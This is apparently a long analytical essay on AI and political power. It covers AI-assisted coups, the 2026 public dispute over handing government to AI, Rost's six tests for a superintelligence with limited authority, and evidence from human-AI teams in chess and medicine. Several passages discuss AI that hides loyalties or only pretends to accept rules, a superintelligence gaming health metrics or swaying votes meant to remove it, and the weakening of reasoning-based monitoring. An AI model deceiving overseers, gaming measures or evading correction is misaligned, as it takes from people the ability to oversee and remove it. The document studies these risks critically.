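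A few people might also have sole access to the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after AI completely takes over AI research will bring at least three years of progress at the recent pace. An executive who used a model four months before everyone else could then effectively be years ahead of them. That executive could get brilliant advice on elections, alliances and gaps in the constitution while opponents relied on much weaker models. In a nation with one leading AI, whoever controlled it would have this advantage.

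Ministers, generals and company heads in a ruling group all have reason to fear a coup by one of the others, and a losing faction might look for public support. But rivals can also make a deal at the public's expense, as the two leading AIs do in *AI 2027*. Rivalry also requires each side to control something the others need, such as troops, money or computer chips.

### An order that two officials refused

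Davidson and colleagues mention the Saturday Night Massacre as a case of officials refusing an order. On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. Cox had demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening.

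Cox was still fired, but the refusals showed the country that something was badly wrong. After a public outcry, Nixon accepted a new special prosecutor, who continued to demand the recordings. The Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand them over in July 1974, and he resigned in August. An obedient AI in Richardson's post would have dismissed Cox without any public protest.

Nixon needed only one willing official, but a military coup usually needs many people, which makes refusal more powerful. Suppose a plot depends on 50 officers and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Real officers watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so a plotter who seems certain of victory has a better chance than that. Fifty copies of one AI, given the same order and information, would probably all obey or all refuse.

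Weapons have changed this kind of leverage before. Drago and Laine retell an argument by MacInnes and colleagues that in the ancient world, scarce bronze let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield and the people around them. Iron, on this account, was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power then spread more widely. Robot soldiers could concentrate power as bronze did if only a few people could command them, even if the robots were cheap.

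### Soldiers that obey the law

AI could also refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to follow the law and to reject requests for such help or for help hiding loyalties in other AIs. An AI officer could be more dependable than a human one in some ways, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. If its training were sound, it would be an advantage that all copies behave alike, because a plotter could not find an exception willing to cooperate. But an AI army loyal to democracy itself would mean handing part of the government to AI.

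The events of 1973 show why "follow the law" is a difficult instruction. Bork believed the president had the authority to dismiss Cox, but a federal judge ruled the following month that the dismissal was illegal. An AI in Bork's position would have had to decide the evening it got the order, without the ruling. Refusing every doubtful order would make an army useless in an emergency, while obeying them all would let a determined president do much that may be illegal.

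Someone could also deceive the AI. If its only information came from the president's office, it might believe it was stopping a coup when it was carrying one out. Many steps towards a coup, such as lobbying and replacing staff, are legal on their own. A leader with a strong majority might also change the law before giving the order. The AI's rules therefore have to forbid some lawful actions too, and its makers have to test those rules against many difficult cases.

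Rules don't constrain an AI that only pretends to accept them. Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to have access to a model's internal workings and training data so they can look for hidden loyalties. They cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which several teams searched for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. A team that could only talk to the model failed to find it. Auditors also need adequate tools, which would be hard to obtain if one national project were far ahead of everyone else.

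Their other proposals would spread control among more people. Armed forces would buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person could command enough of it to stage a coup. AI companies would protect their models even from their own executives, and would share the most useful abilities with legislators and auditors. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI as a centre of power alongside people, states and companies, also proposes laws that automatically end emergency uses of AI, and independent boards that can withdraw permission. These measures work only if somebody can enforce the expiry date or the board's decision.

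### One system with both the economy and the army

If one AI already runs most of a country's economy and commands its armed forces, it is too late for slow adoption to help the public. Slow adoption would have helped earlier, because the public keeps some leverage as long as the army needs human soldiers.

People would keep their votes, property and legal protections only as long as the AI, or whoever commanded it, chose to respect them. A court can order the government to pay a pension, but it relies on officials and police to carry out the order, and the AI would now be doing their work. Elections might continue out of conviction or habit, but the public could do little if a president who lost refused to leave.

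The government's rivals at home would also lose most of their power. A general without troops or a factory owner whose factories take instructions from the AI could object, but neither could force a change. Other nations with their own AIs might still restrain the government, though they would probably care more about threats to themselves than about how it treated its citizens.

An AI that refuses unlawful orders could still protect people even if no one needed them. If the AI would not help cancel an election, the president would have no army to enforce the cancellation. But people would have to build this protection correctly beforehand, because they might be unable to detect or correct a mistake later. The AI would also have to interpret disputed laws, which would give it some of the power that judges have now.

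Davidson and colleagues would avoid this position. They advise against a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and their rule requiring several suppliers would prevent one AI from controlling the whole army. They want governments to adopt such limits before AI can help much with a coup, while nobody knows who would be in a position to attempt one. At that stage, a president who might lose the next election has good reason to limit powers her opponent could inherit.

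## The 2026 dispute over handing government to AI

In the autumn of 2026, prominent people in and around the AI industry argued about whether to deliberately hand control to AI. People could also lose control without agreeing to it, either gradually or through a coup. The blogger Scott Alexander defended some forms of deliberate handover in October, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea that month in a lecture at Harvard. In November, senior figures at OpenAI and Meta also spoke out against it. A news report then attributed a version of the idea to people at Anthropic, and the company's chief executive denied supporting it.

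### Handover and replacement

Alexander separates two views that critics often treat as one. *Successionism* holds that AIs should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if they kill people or override their interests. Alexander thinks this is very bad. *Handoverism*, which he finds plausible, holds that people should put their own interests first, and that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests well. A successionist could therefore welcome a flourishing machine civilisation that replaced humanity, which a handoverist would consider a disaster.

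Alexander bases his case for handing government to AI on a view of the state as a service provider that supplies coordination, public order and redistribution. He contrasts this with a nationalist outlook in which the leader embodies the life of a people. He argues that cities would eventually use robots to collect rubbish if robots did it more safely and cleanly than humans, and he sees no reason to make an exception for legislators or presidents, who also claim to be public servants.

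The comparison is convincing for much of what governments do. Hardly anyone minds if software calculates a pension, as long as the amount is right. But legislators also decide what the service should be. If a town can afford either a swimming pool or a bus route, an AI can estimate how many people would use each, but swimmers and passengers will still disagree about which matters more. Alexander's service provider therefore needs a way to find out what people want and to decide between competing wishes. His proposals differ mainly in who does this.

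### An army, a president and millions of delegates

Alexander's most modest proposal is an army of AI soldiers loyal to the democratic system rather than to any person or group. He thinks democracy will need one once human workers and soldiers lose their leverage, because whoever commands the robots could then take over. He prefers this to requiring the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to all approve each order, because they could conspire to take over together. In theory, a majority of voters could approve each order with their own digital keys, but Alexander doubts that any country would set this up.

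Under this proposal, people would still decide almost everything, including who governs, what the laws are and when to go to war. But the AI soldiers would make the final judgment on whether an order was an attack on democracy. Alexander accepts that this is a handover, and compares it to the trust countries already place in human soldiers, "just more final".

He also points out that a would-be dictator needs to succeed only once, so defenders of freedom have to stop every attempt. Suppose the leaders who command a robot army have a 1% chance each year of using it to seize power. The chance of at least one takeover in a century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An army loyal to democracy replaces this yearly risk with a one-time risk of getting its values wrong at the start. If that risk were 20%, handover would be more dangerous over the first two decades and much safer over the century.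 The numbers are invented, but they show why someone who thinks in centuries might accept a risk that looks reckless to a president with four years in office. The comparison doesn't account for how bad each failure would be. Countries have often recovered from dictatorship, but a mistake in the army's values might be permanent. Alexander thinks a dictator with advanced enough technology could also rule forever.

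A bolder proposal would let an AI stand for president. Alexander imagines an election in 2028 between four human politicians and a perfectly aligned "Claude 10". The AI is more intelligent than the others, cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and has thought carefully about when to follow its own judgement and when to defer to the public. Its policies are the closest to the reader's own. He expects readers to assume it has a hidden flaw, and asks how they would vote if it didn't.

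Voters would still choose who governs, and presumably they could choose someone else four years later. Between elections, an AI would make the decisions a president makes now. But no real voter would be in the position Alexander describes. She would see a candidate that appeared honest and kind, and an AI that was only pretending would give the same speeches. Voters have this problem with human candidates too, but they have long experience of how people lie and what politicians tend to want.

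Alexander's parliament of personal delegates would remove the politicians. Each citizen would train an AI on her political views by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite commentator and listing where she disagrees with them. The AI would study every bill, negotiate with everyone else's AIs and vote as she would if she knew more and had thousands of hours to spare. She could override it at any time.

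The proposal addresses a weakness of direct democracy. Alexander jokes about a Californian ballot measure called the End Homelessness Act that gives one cent to ending homelessness and, at the bottom, $10 billion to a special interest. A busy voter might read only the title, but her delegate would read the whole measure. Of the three proposals, this one gives ordinary people the most to decide, because their views guide every vote and they can veto their delegate.

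Small errors could still change the result if the delegates shared them. Suppose 51% of citizens oppose a bill and 49% support it. If the delegates mistakenly vote yes for 3% of the opponents and make no other mistakes, the bill passes with 50.5% of the vote, although more than 98% of delegates voted as their owners wished. Most people who checked would find that their own delegate had voted correctly. Overriding a delegate could also undo a deal it had made. If it had promised a citizen's vote on fishing quotas in return for support for her local hospital, she could lose that support by changing her vote.

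### Hands off the wheel

Ball thinks people are more likely to hand control to AI through competition than through an election. OpenAI published his lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own. He asks his audience to imagine a company whose AIs do the research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture the products. It outperforms its competitors, including those whose staff use AI to help them. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a powerful incentive to give up control, even if none of them believes that machines ought to rule.

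If this happened throughout the economy, people would no longer dominate commerce, and the market might serve machines' demands at least as much as people's. Ball leaves open what would follow. The machines might care about humans and share the wealth, a few people might hold extraordinary power, or everyone might lose influence together. The "silent consensus" is the expectation that human primacy will end, which he finds common in Silicon Valley but seldom hears anyone state openly.

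According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Ball told Axios that the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that they "don't always think it's good". A researcher who expects owners to give up control but dreads it would share that view and still agree with Ball's objection to it.

Ball and Alexander begin from much the same premise. Ball warns in his essay *These Parchment Barriers* that AI may end the protection people get from the state's dependence on them. He concludes that no amount of scientific progress or economic growth is worth losing long-run individual autonomy. Alexander concludes that if people are going to lose this protection anyway, they need machines that will protect democracy in their place.

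*Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, an article in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, describes how Ball defended human primacy in the lecture. He argued that humanity built society and civilisation, and that this justifies its continued control over events. In his view, AIs may "join that conversation", but they must recognise that it is a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

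An inheritance of this kind can justify owning property, but it doesn't determine who should manage the property. A family that built a company over four generations may reasonably refuse to give it away and still hire an outsider to run it. Alexander's AI president would be a hired manager like this. Ball's best reply is that the family still owns the company only if it can fire the manager, which raises the problem of leverage again.

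The Harvard Salient agrees with Ball that people should keep their primacy but finds his defence thin, because he gives no account of virtue or of what makes human rule good. In his positive vision, AI expands human knowledge and people ask bolder questions, but the article finds this vague. It also objects to his remedies, which it describes as restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few, using incentives and agreements with companies, and perhaps nationalising the industry. It suspects that the result would be a monopoly that included OpenAI. That objection is fair, since a coup is easier when a small group has sole access to advanced AI, but it bears more on Ball's remedies than on his claim that people should stay in charge.

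### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

The dispute reached a much larger audience on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing unnamed sources, that executives at other companies were resisting a view they believed many people at Anthropic held, that superintelligent AI ought to take over some of the decisions people make now. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes the view more narrowly, as a consensus among some employees associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has repeatedly advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

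Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduces in full. He denied believing that people should "surrender human free will" to AI and called the suggestion absurd. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks the same argument is decisive against government by AI.

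Amodei then distinguished governing from doing particular tasks. An AI might drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program without running the world. He thinks this kind of automation could save many lives, but he would consider limits where AI builds the next generation of AI, where it destroys jobs too quickly, and where researchers rely on it to make other AIs safe. He added that people may prefer to do some activities themselves even if AI does them better. He wants society, governments, companies and individual consumers to share decisions about what to automate.

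Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate these two questions. An AI that checks whether applicants for a disability benefit meet the rules is doing a task. If it also drafts, tests and revises the rules, and officials approve its drafts unread, it is making social policy, though each addition might look like one more task. Military AI is even harder to classify. Aiming a weapon is a task, but in Alexander's first proposal the AIs that hold the weapons are the final guarantee of the constitution. Amodei has said fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy, though he also says Anthropic risked its future by refusing to let its existing models be used for them.

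Amodei's rivals had commented earlier in the month. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported on 4 November that Altman opposed ceding control of the future to superintelligence and thought the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Altman also said that curing cancer in exchange for all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither man named Anthropic in these remarks.

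None of the speakers was a neutral observer.

- **Amodei** was defending a company whose shares had begun trading about a week earlier. Anthropic sells the automation of tasks, which is the kind of AI use that his distinction leaves open.
- **Altman** competes with Anthropic, and OpenAI gains if customers and governments see it as the company that keeps people in control.
- **Wang** also works for a competitor, and wrote his post after Anthropic had announced a major mathematical result.
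- **Ball** works for OpenAI, although he speaks for himself.

Rivals had a further reason to distance themselves. Yeni Şafak reports that they privately worried that talk of ceding control would increase political opposition to AI, which would affect all of them. These reasons make their statements weak evidence of what their companies will do, though they don't show that anyone was insincere.

Amodei accused some chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation is largely fair about products, since every leading laboratory sells models that do more and more work without supervision. But OpenAI had already gone beyond slogans by pausing some of its training in September.

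The evidence that Amodei secretly favours handing government to AI is thin. The *Straits Times* points to two earlier remarks that he did not address. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around. In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The first remark is a prediction rather than a recommendation, and the second could apply to surgery or driving as easily as to government. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises the laboratories, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

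Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disagrees. He thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That figure depends heavily on how handover is defined. Williams means an all-powerful AI with ultimate control over humanity's future, while Alexander would count even an AI army that defends elections as a partial handover. Axios's report and Amodei's denial can both be true, because many Anthropic employees may hold a view that he rejects.

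### Is there another plan?

Zvi argues that every alternative to handing government to AI that he has seen either involves something worse or is so unstable that it would fall apart. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies know the public does not want a handover but have no better idea, so they speak of democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with the help of wiser AIs, will work out the details.

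Zvi's argument depends on what happens after a country refuses to hand government to AI. Suppose a parliament bans AI from making top-level decisions but allows superintelligent advisers. Ministers who follow the advice do better than those who don't, so voters and parties come to favour them. A ministry that takes a month to reach its own conclusion falls behind a foreign government that accepts its AI's answer in an hour. The ban might remain in force while ministers followed the AI's advice on almost everything. Similarly, an OpenAI employee who writes as roon said that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations have prospered by giving more of themselves to the machines.

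Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at Harvard and OpenAI, has proposed the most specific alternative. He wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. People would remain in charge because they would control the strongest systems. Barak accepts that this would fail on the current path, because AI capabilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them. His plan requires a limit on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

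Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, also rejected the supposed consensus in favour of handover. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, proposes that laboratories report how much of their own research they have automated with AI, so that governments have a much better view of what is happening. These reports would not stop the owners in Ball's example from giving up control, but governments would know how much they had given up.

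OpenAI proposed a limit of its own on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes its two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, though these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman want the test for the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor the models.

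OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suppose a model gives the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

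A laboratory can measure perplexity cheaply and compare models over time, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it governs or plans. Later training can also make a model much better at long tasks while barely improving its perplexity. OpenAI proposes to use the measure alongside other evaluations, and it would certainly need them. It would also need its competitors to accept the limits. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

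Researchers now monitor many models by reading their written reasoning. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's warning that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. A limit that depended on monitoring would then have to be stricter for the most capable models, which a laboratory would gain most from releasing.

Supporting these proposals means conceding part of Zvi's argument. A limit strict enough for people to follow an AI's reasoning would exclude most of what "superintelligence" usually means. If the limit let AI far surpass people, even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control, as OpenAI accepts in its own essay. The practical alternative to handover therefore seems to be a less capable AI, at least for many years, and the difficulty is getting every country and company with enough chips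 to settle for one.

### Six tests for an AI with limited power

A country might try to avoid the choice by giving a superintelligence only a small part of its government. Rost tests a fairly cautious version, in which the AI has authority over one specified area, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep everything else, can suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew its authority at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the AI is trying to do its job. Rost applies six conditions and considers an arrangement inadequate if it fails any of them.

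| Condition | What it requires | Result for the superintelligence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons behind its use of power | Fails | Its advantage comes from reasoning that people cannot follow |
| Accountability | Others can see what it does, demand a justification and impose sanctions | Depends on technical progress | Overseers may be unable to judge its justifications |
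| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress | No one has shown how to guarantee this in a system able to resist |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power over them | Fails | The gap in ability is itself the source of the power |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better design might help | It outperforms them at nearly everything, so its remit tends to grow |
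| Institutional resilience | Government can cope if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help | The country depends on a single system |

Whether legitimacy fails depends on whether the AI's reasoning is merely hidden or too difficult for people to follow. The company behind the sentencing program in *State v. Loomis* claimed its method as a trade secret, and the court could not compel it to disclose the method, but a statistician who saw it could have understood it. Better tools might reveal a superintelligence's reasoning if it is only hidden, but publishing reasoning that no human mind could follow would achieve nothing. Rost expects the second problem, because an AI that used only reasoning people could follow would lose much of its advantage over them. But he accepts that legitimacy would become an engineering problem if he is wrong.

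John Danaher, an Irish philosopher, had raised a similar concern in 2016 about far simpler systems. He called rule by algorithm "algocracy" and argued that a legitimate public decision needs more than a good outcome. The people it affects should also be able to take part in making it and understand how it was made. Algorithms that sift huge amounts of data can make this impossible even when they are accurate. Danaher doubted that human review would solve the problem, because reviewers who cannot follow a calculation can do little to check it.

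Knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian who knows exactly what her neighbour should eat still has no right to lock his fridge. Alexander's argument needs more than expertise, and the philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" comes closest to supplying it. On this view, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A sailor who wants to reach port has reason to obey a good pilot even if he can't read the charts himself.

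The sailor can at least see whether the ship arrives. A superintelligent government would be harder to judge, because it would change the whole economy and no one could see how the country would have done without it. It would also understand the statistics better than the people using them to assess it. Suppose it promised to make people healthier and measured this by hospital admissions. It could reduce admissions by preventing illness or by making hospitals harder to get into. Citizens would notice if hospitals became harder to get into, but a superintelligence could probably find ways to manipulate the numbers that they wouldn't notice.

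*Non-domination*, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, concerns what a ruler could do to people at will, even if it never does so. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at any time for any reason has cause to laugh at his jokes and think twice before complaining about the boiler, even if he is kind and hasn't threatened to evict her in twenty years. A lease that a court will enforce makes her freer even if he behaves as before, because she no longer depends on his kindness.

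When a human institution dominates people, the usual remedy is to reform it through stronger courts, narrower powers or new officials. Rost argues that this doesn't work when the power comes from a gap in ability. A parliament may have a legal right to end the AI's role, but that right gives it no control if the AI can always arrange the outcome of the vote. Even if the AI never did so, people would still depend on its goodwill, as tenants depend on a kind landlord's.

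The AI's limited remit could grow in at least three ways. A parliament might see that it handles treaties well and vote to give it trade policy too. In a pandemic or financial crash, it might act beyond its powers, and people might approve afterwards because it worked. Or the boundaries might be unclear from the start, since a decision about energy is often also a decision about security. Every step could be lawful and popular, but together they would still leave elected institutions with little to decide.

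The European Union has a procedure for resisting this sort of expansion. National parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposed law should be left to member states, and if they cast a third of the available votes, the European Commission must review it. They first reached this threshold in 2012, over a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments didn't support it, not because it accepted the objection. The parliaments could stop the proposal partly because they understood it and had political allies. They would find it much harder to resist an institution that could show, in every case, that it would do the job better.

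These failures are worse because they share a cause. Human institutions can often fail one test and pass the others. A central bank may explain itself badly, for example, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. When an AI is far more capable than citizens, they cannot follow its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions, so the safeguards that depend on these abilities fail together.

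One objection is that Rost's tests are biased, because he built them from theories that require rulers to be understandable and then applied them to a ruler defined as beyond understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, so not everything fails the tests. This answers the charge that the tests are useless, but only partly answers the charge of bias. Someone who judges governments purely by results could accept his whole analysis and still decide that this kind of legitimacy was worth giving up. Rost also considers only a single AI. Several superintelligences that checked one another might do better on resilience and non-domination, if they didn't conspire.

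### Is self-government valuable in itself?

Much of the dispute is about whether people should govern themselves only because it tends to work, or also because it is theirs to do. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a *New York Times* column in Bulgarian translation, Ezra Klein imagines that Americans can press a red button that makes China the world's leading power, so far ahead that Americans can barely understand what is happening at the frontier of science or geopolitics. In return, Americans become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and machines that do their work, but they can never take back the control they gave up. Klein then replaces China with AI.

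Many people would refuse to press the button, but their refusal doesn't show that they value self-government for its own sake. They might distrust China's government or dislike their country losing status. They might also want to keep the option of changing their minds, which is a good reason for someone who cares only about results and isn't sure what they will be.

A cleaner test would remove those reasons. Suppose an AI has governed a country for ten years. Its people are healthier, safer and better off than their neighbours, they trust the figures, and they will vote tomorrow on whether to keep it. They know that it will leave if dismissed, and that human politicians will do somewhat worse. Voting to dismiss it is a mistake if only results matter, but could be reasonable if self-government matters in itself, just as an adult might reasonably manage his own money even though his sister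 would get a better return.

The case for judging government by its results is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because bad government kills people. If 10,000 people whom an AI would have saved died each year under human rule, their families could fairly ask what the rest of the country had gained. An essay from Forethought goes further and recommends handing decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on moral philosophy. It argues that they would be more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe. People have made terrible moral mistakes, such as slavery, while believing they were right. But people would also have to decide which AIs reflected well, using the same moral judgement that the proposal was supposed to improve on.

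The essay also answers the complaint that handover would disenfranchise people. It argues that without a handover, far more beings might be disenfranchised in more serious ways, because the future may contain huge numbers of digital minds without rights. It suggests, among other things, giving AIs basic political rights. This point is serious if such minds can suffer or have interests, though it changes the question from how well AIs would serve people to whose government it is. Ball, who claims that the conversation is a human one, directly denies that AIs should have an equal part in it.

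In an election with 100 million voters, one person's vote almost never changes the result, so an individual would lose very little control over government if an AI took over. But she may lose equality. In a democracy no citizen has a better claim to rule than any other, and the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. Under a fair AI ruler, citizens might remain equal to one another, perhaps more so than they are now. But they would have to trust that the ruler was fair, and none of them could ever earn the highest office by being better at the job. According to NDTV Profit, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, gave a religious reason for keeping people in charge, citing the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth.

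Amodei's "never" and Ball's refusal to trade autonomy for any amount of progress are both much stronger than the claim that self-government is valuable in itself. A person can value self-government for its own sake without putting it above everything else. She might accept an AI government to end a famine, just as she might value privacy and still let a doctor examine her. The argument from non-domination gives her a reason to insist on being able to end the arrangement, since accepting help for five years is quite different from accepting a ruler no one can remove.

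Alexander's proposed army of AIs loyal to democracy would be harder to reverse than his proposed AI president, though the president seems the more radical change. Voters could replace the president after four years. The army would change very little in daily life, but no later generation could remove it by force if its idea of democracy turned out to be wrong. The army would also decide whether an election result took effect if the AI president lost and refused to leave.

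## People checking a machine that is better than they are

Citizens in Alexander's parliament could overrule their AI delegates at any time, and Albania's Constitutional Court wants institutions to keep AI under human oversight. Both arrangements give people the final say over software that may be better at the task than they are. Researchers can measure whether having that final say improves the decisions. Chess offers one of the longest records. People have worked alongside stronger programs for two decades, and every game has a clear result.

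### The rise and fall of the centaur

Chess players call a program that chooses moves an *engine*, and a person working with one a *centaur*. In freestyle chess, players may use any computer help. A sponsor in Abu Dhabi backed eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* describes one in which three grandmasters, working with computers and human helpers, knocked out every entrant that relied mainly on engines except an unknown team called ZackS, which won the tournament. ZackS turned out to be two American amateurs who were very good at working with several engines.

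The centaurs' moves were also good, though not by every measure. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances from these tournaments with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using a later chess engine to judge the moves. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the engine's choice of move, but their average mistake was slightly larger than the computers'.

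Centaurs still had an advantage over unassisted engines in 2014, when 30 players entered a tournament that its director, Nickel, describes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against unassisted engines, lost 13 and drawn 59, a lead of about one point in every ten games. People decided how long an engine should spend on a position, compared engines that disagreed, and chose between moves that an engine rated as equal. They also lost time operating the software and sometimes made mistakes with it. Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with the white pieces, so Nickel thought they were mainly exploiting advantages from the opening. A centaur team led by Anson Williams of England won the tournament, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

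By 2017 it was hard to find an advantage for centaurs, teams of a human and an engine, over engines playing alone. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Ozymandias, 2017), a competitor's tally on a chess forum, lists an unassisted engine called Zor with 11.5 points from 20 games, while the best centaurs had 11. In an earlier count, 89% of games had ended in draws. The tally is weak evidence on its own because the competitor had corrected some results himself, but the advantage also became hard to find in correspondence chess.

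Correspondence chess players can spend weeks on a move, and most of their events allow engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), by the 32nd world champion, explains how he used to beat opponents who also had engines. In one game, a published analysis recommended castling, which engines of the time also preferred because it kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a certain draw and found a rook move that won. Engines based on neural networks then eliminated most such weaknesses. Edwards took the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

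The next final ended in August 2025. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws, and the other ten were wins only because one player, a former champion, had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten people shared the title. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95% of games between top-rated correspondence players are draws, and attributes this mainly to strong engines.

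Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so once both sides have nearly perfect help, neither can win, however clever its human partner is. Draws on this scale therefore don't prove that people contribute nothing. Nobody knows of a similar limit in medicine or government. But people no longer decide which chess engine to trust when two disagree. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice.

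*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports Gwern Branwen's prediction that no useful partnership of human and machine would last more than ten years before the human became a liability. A commenter objected that chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, unlike most human work. That is a good reason not to apply the ten-year figure elsewhere, but it doesn't tell us whether people would keep their advantage in messier work or just lose it later.

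### Pairs in the laboratory and the clinic

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzes 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but statistically significant. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested older AI.

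Adding an AI tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding people tended to do harm when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. The bird experts could tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, while the people judging reviews often rejected good advice. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, sums this up as "Poor Performers Make Poor Supervisors". Pairs also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, according to MIT Sloan (2024).

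More recent medical results are encouraging about AI but don't settle what the human adds. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening in which an AI scored the risk first. Two radiologists read the X-rays with the highest scores, and one read each of the others. In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

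But no group in the trial had the AI decide alone, so although the trial shows that radiologists do better with this AI, it can't show whether they improve on what the AI would do by itself. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) makes the same point about chess research, where better human play does not establish that a player and an engine together have any advantage over the engine alone.

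Relying on AI may also make people worse at checking it. Another study from 2025 followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed, but loss of practice is a plausible explanation.

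### The arithmetic of overruling

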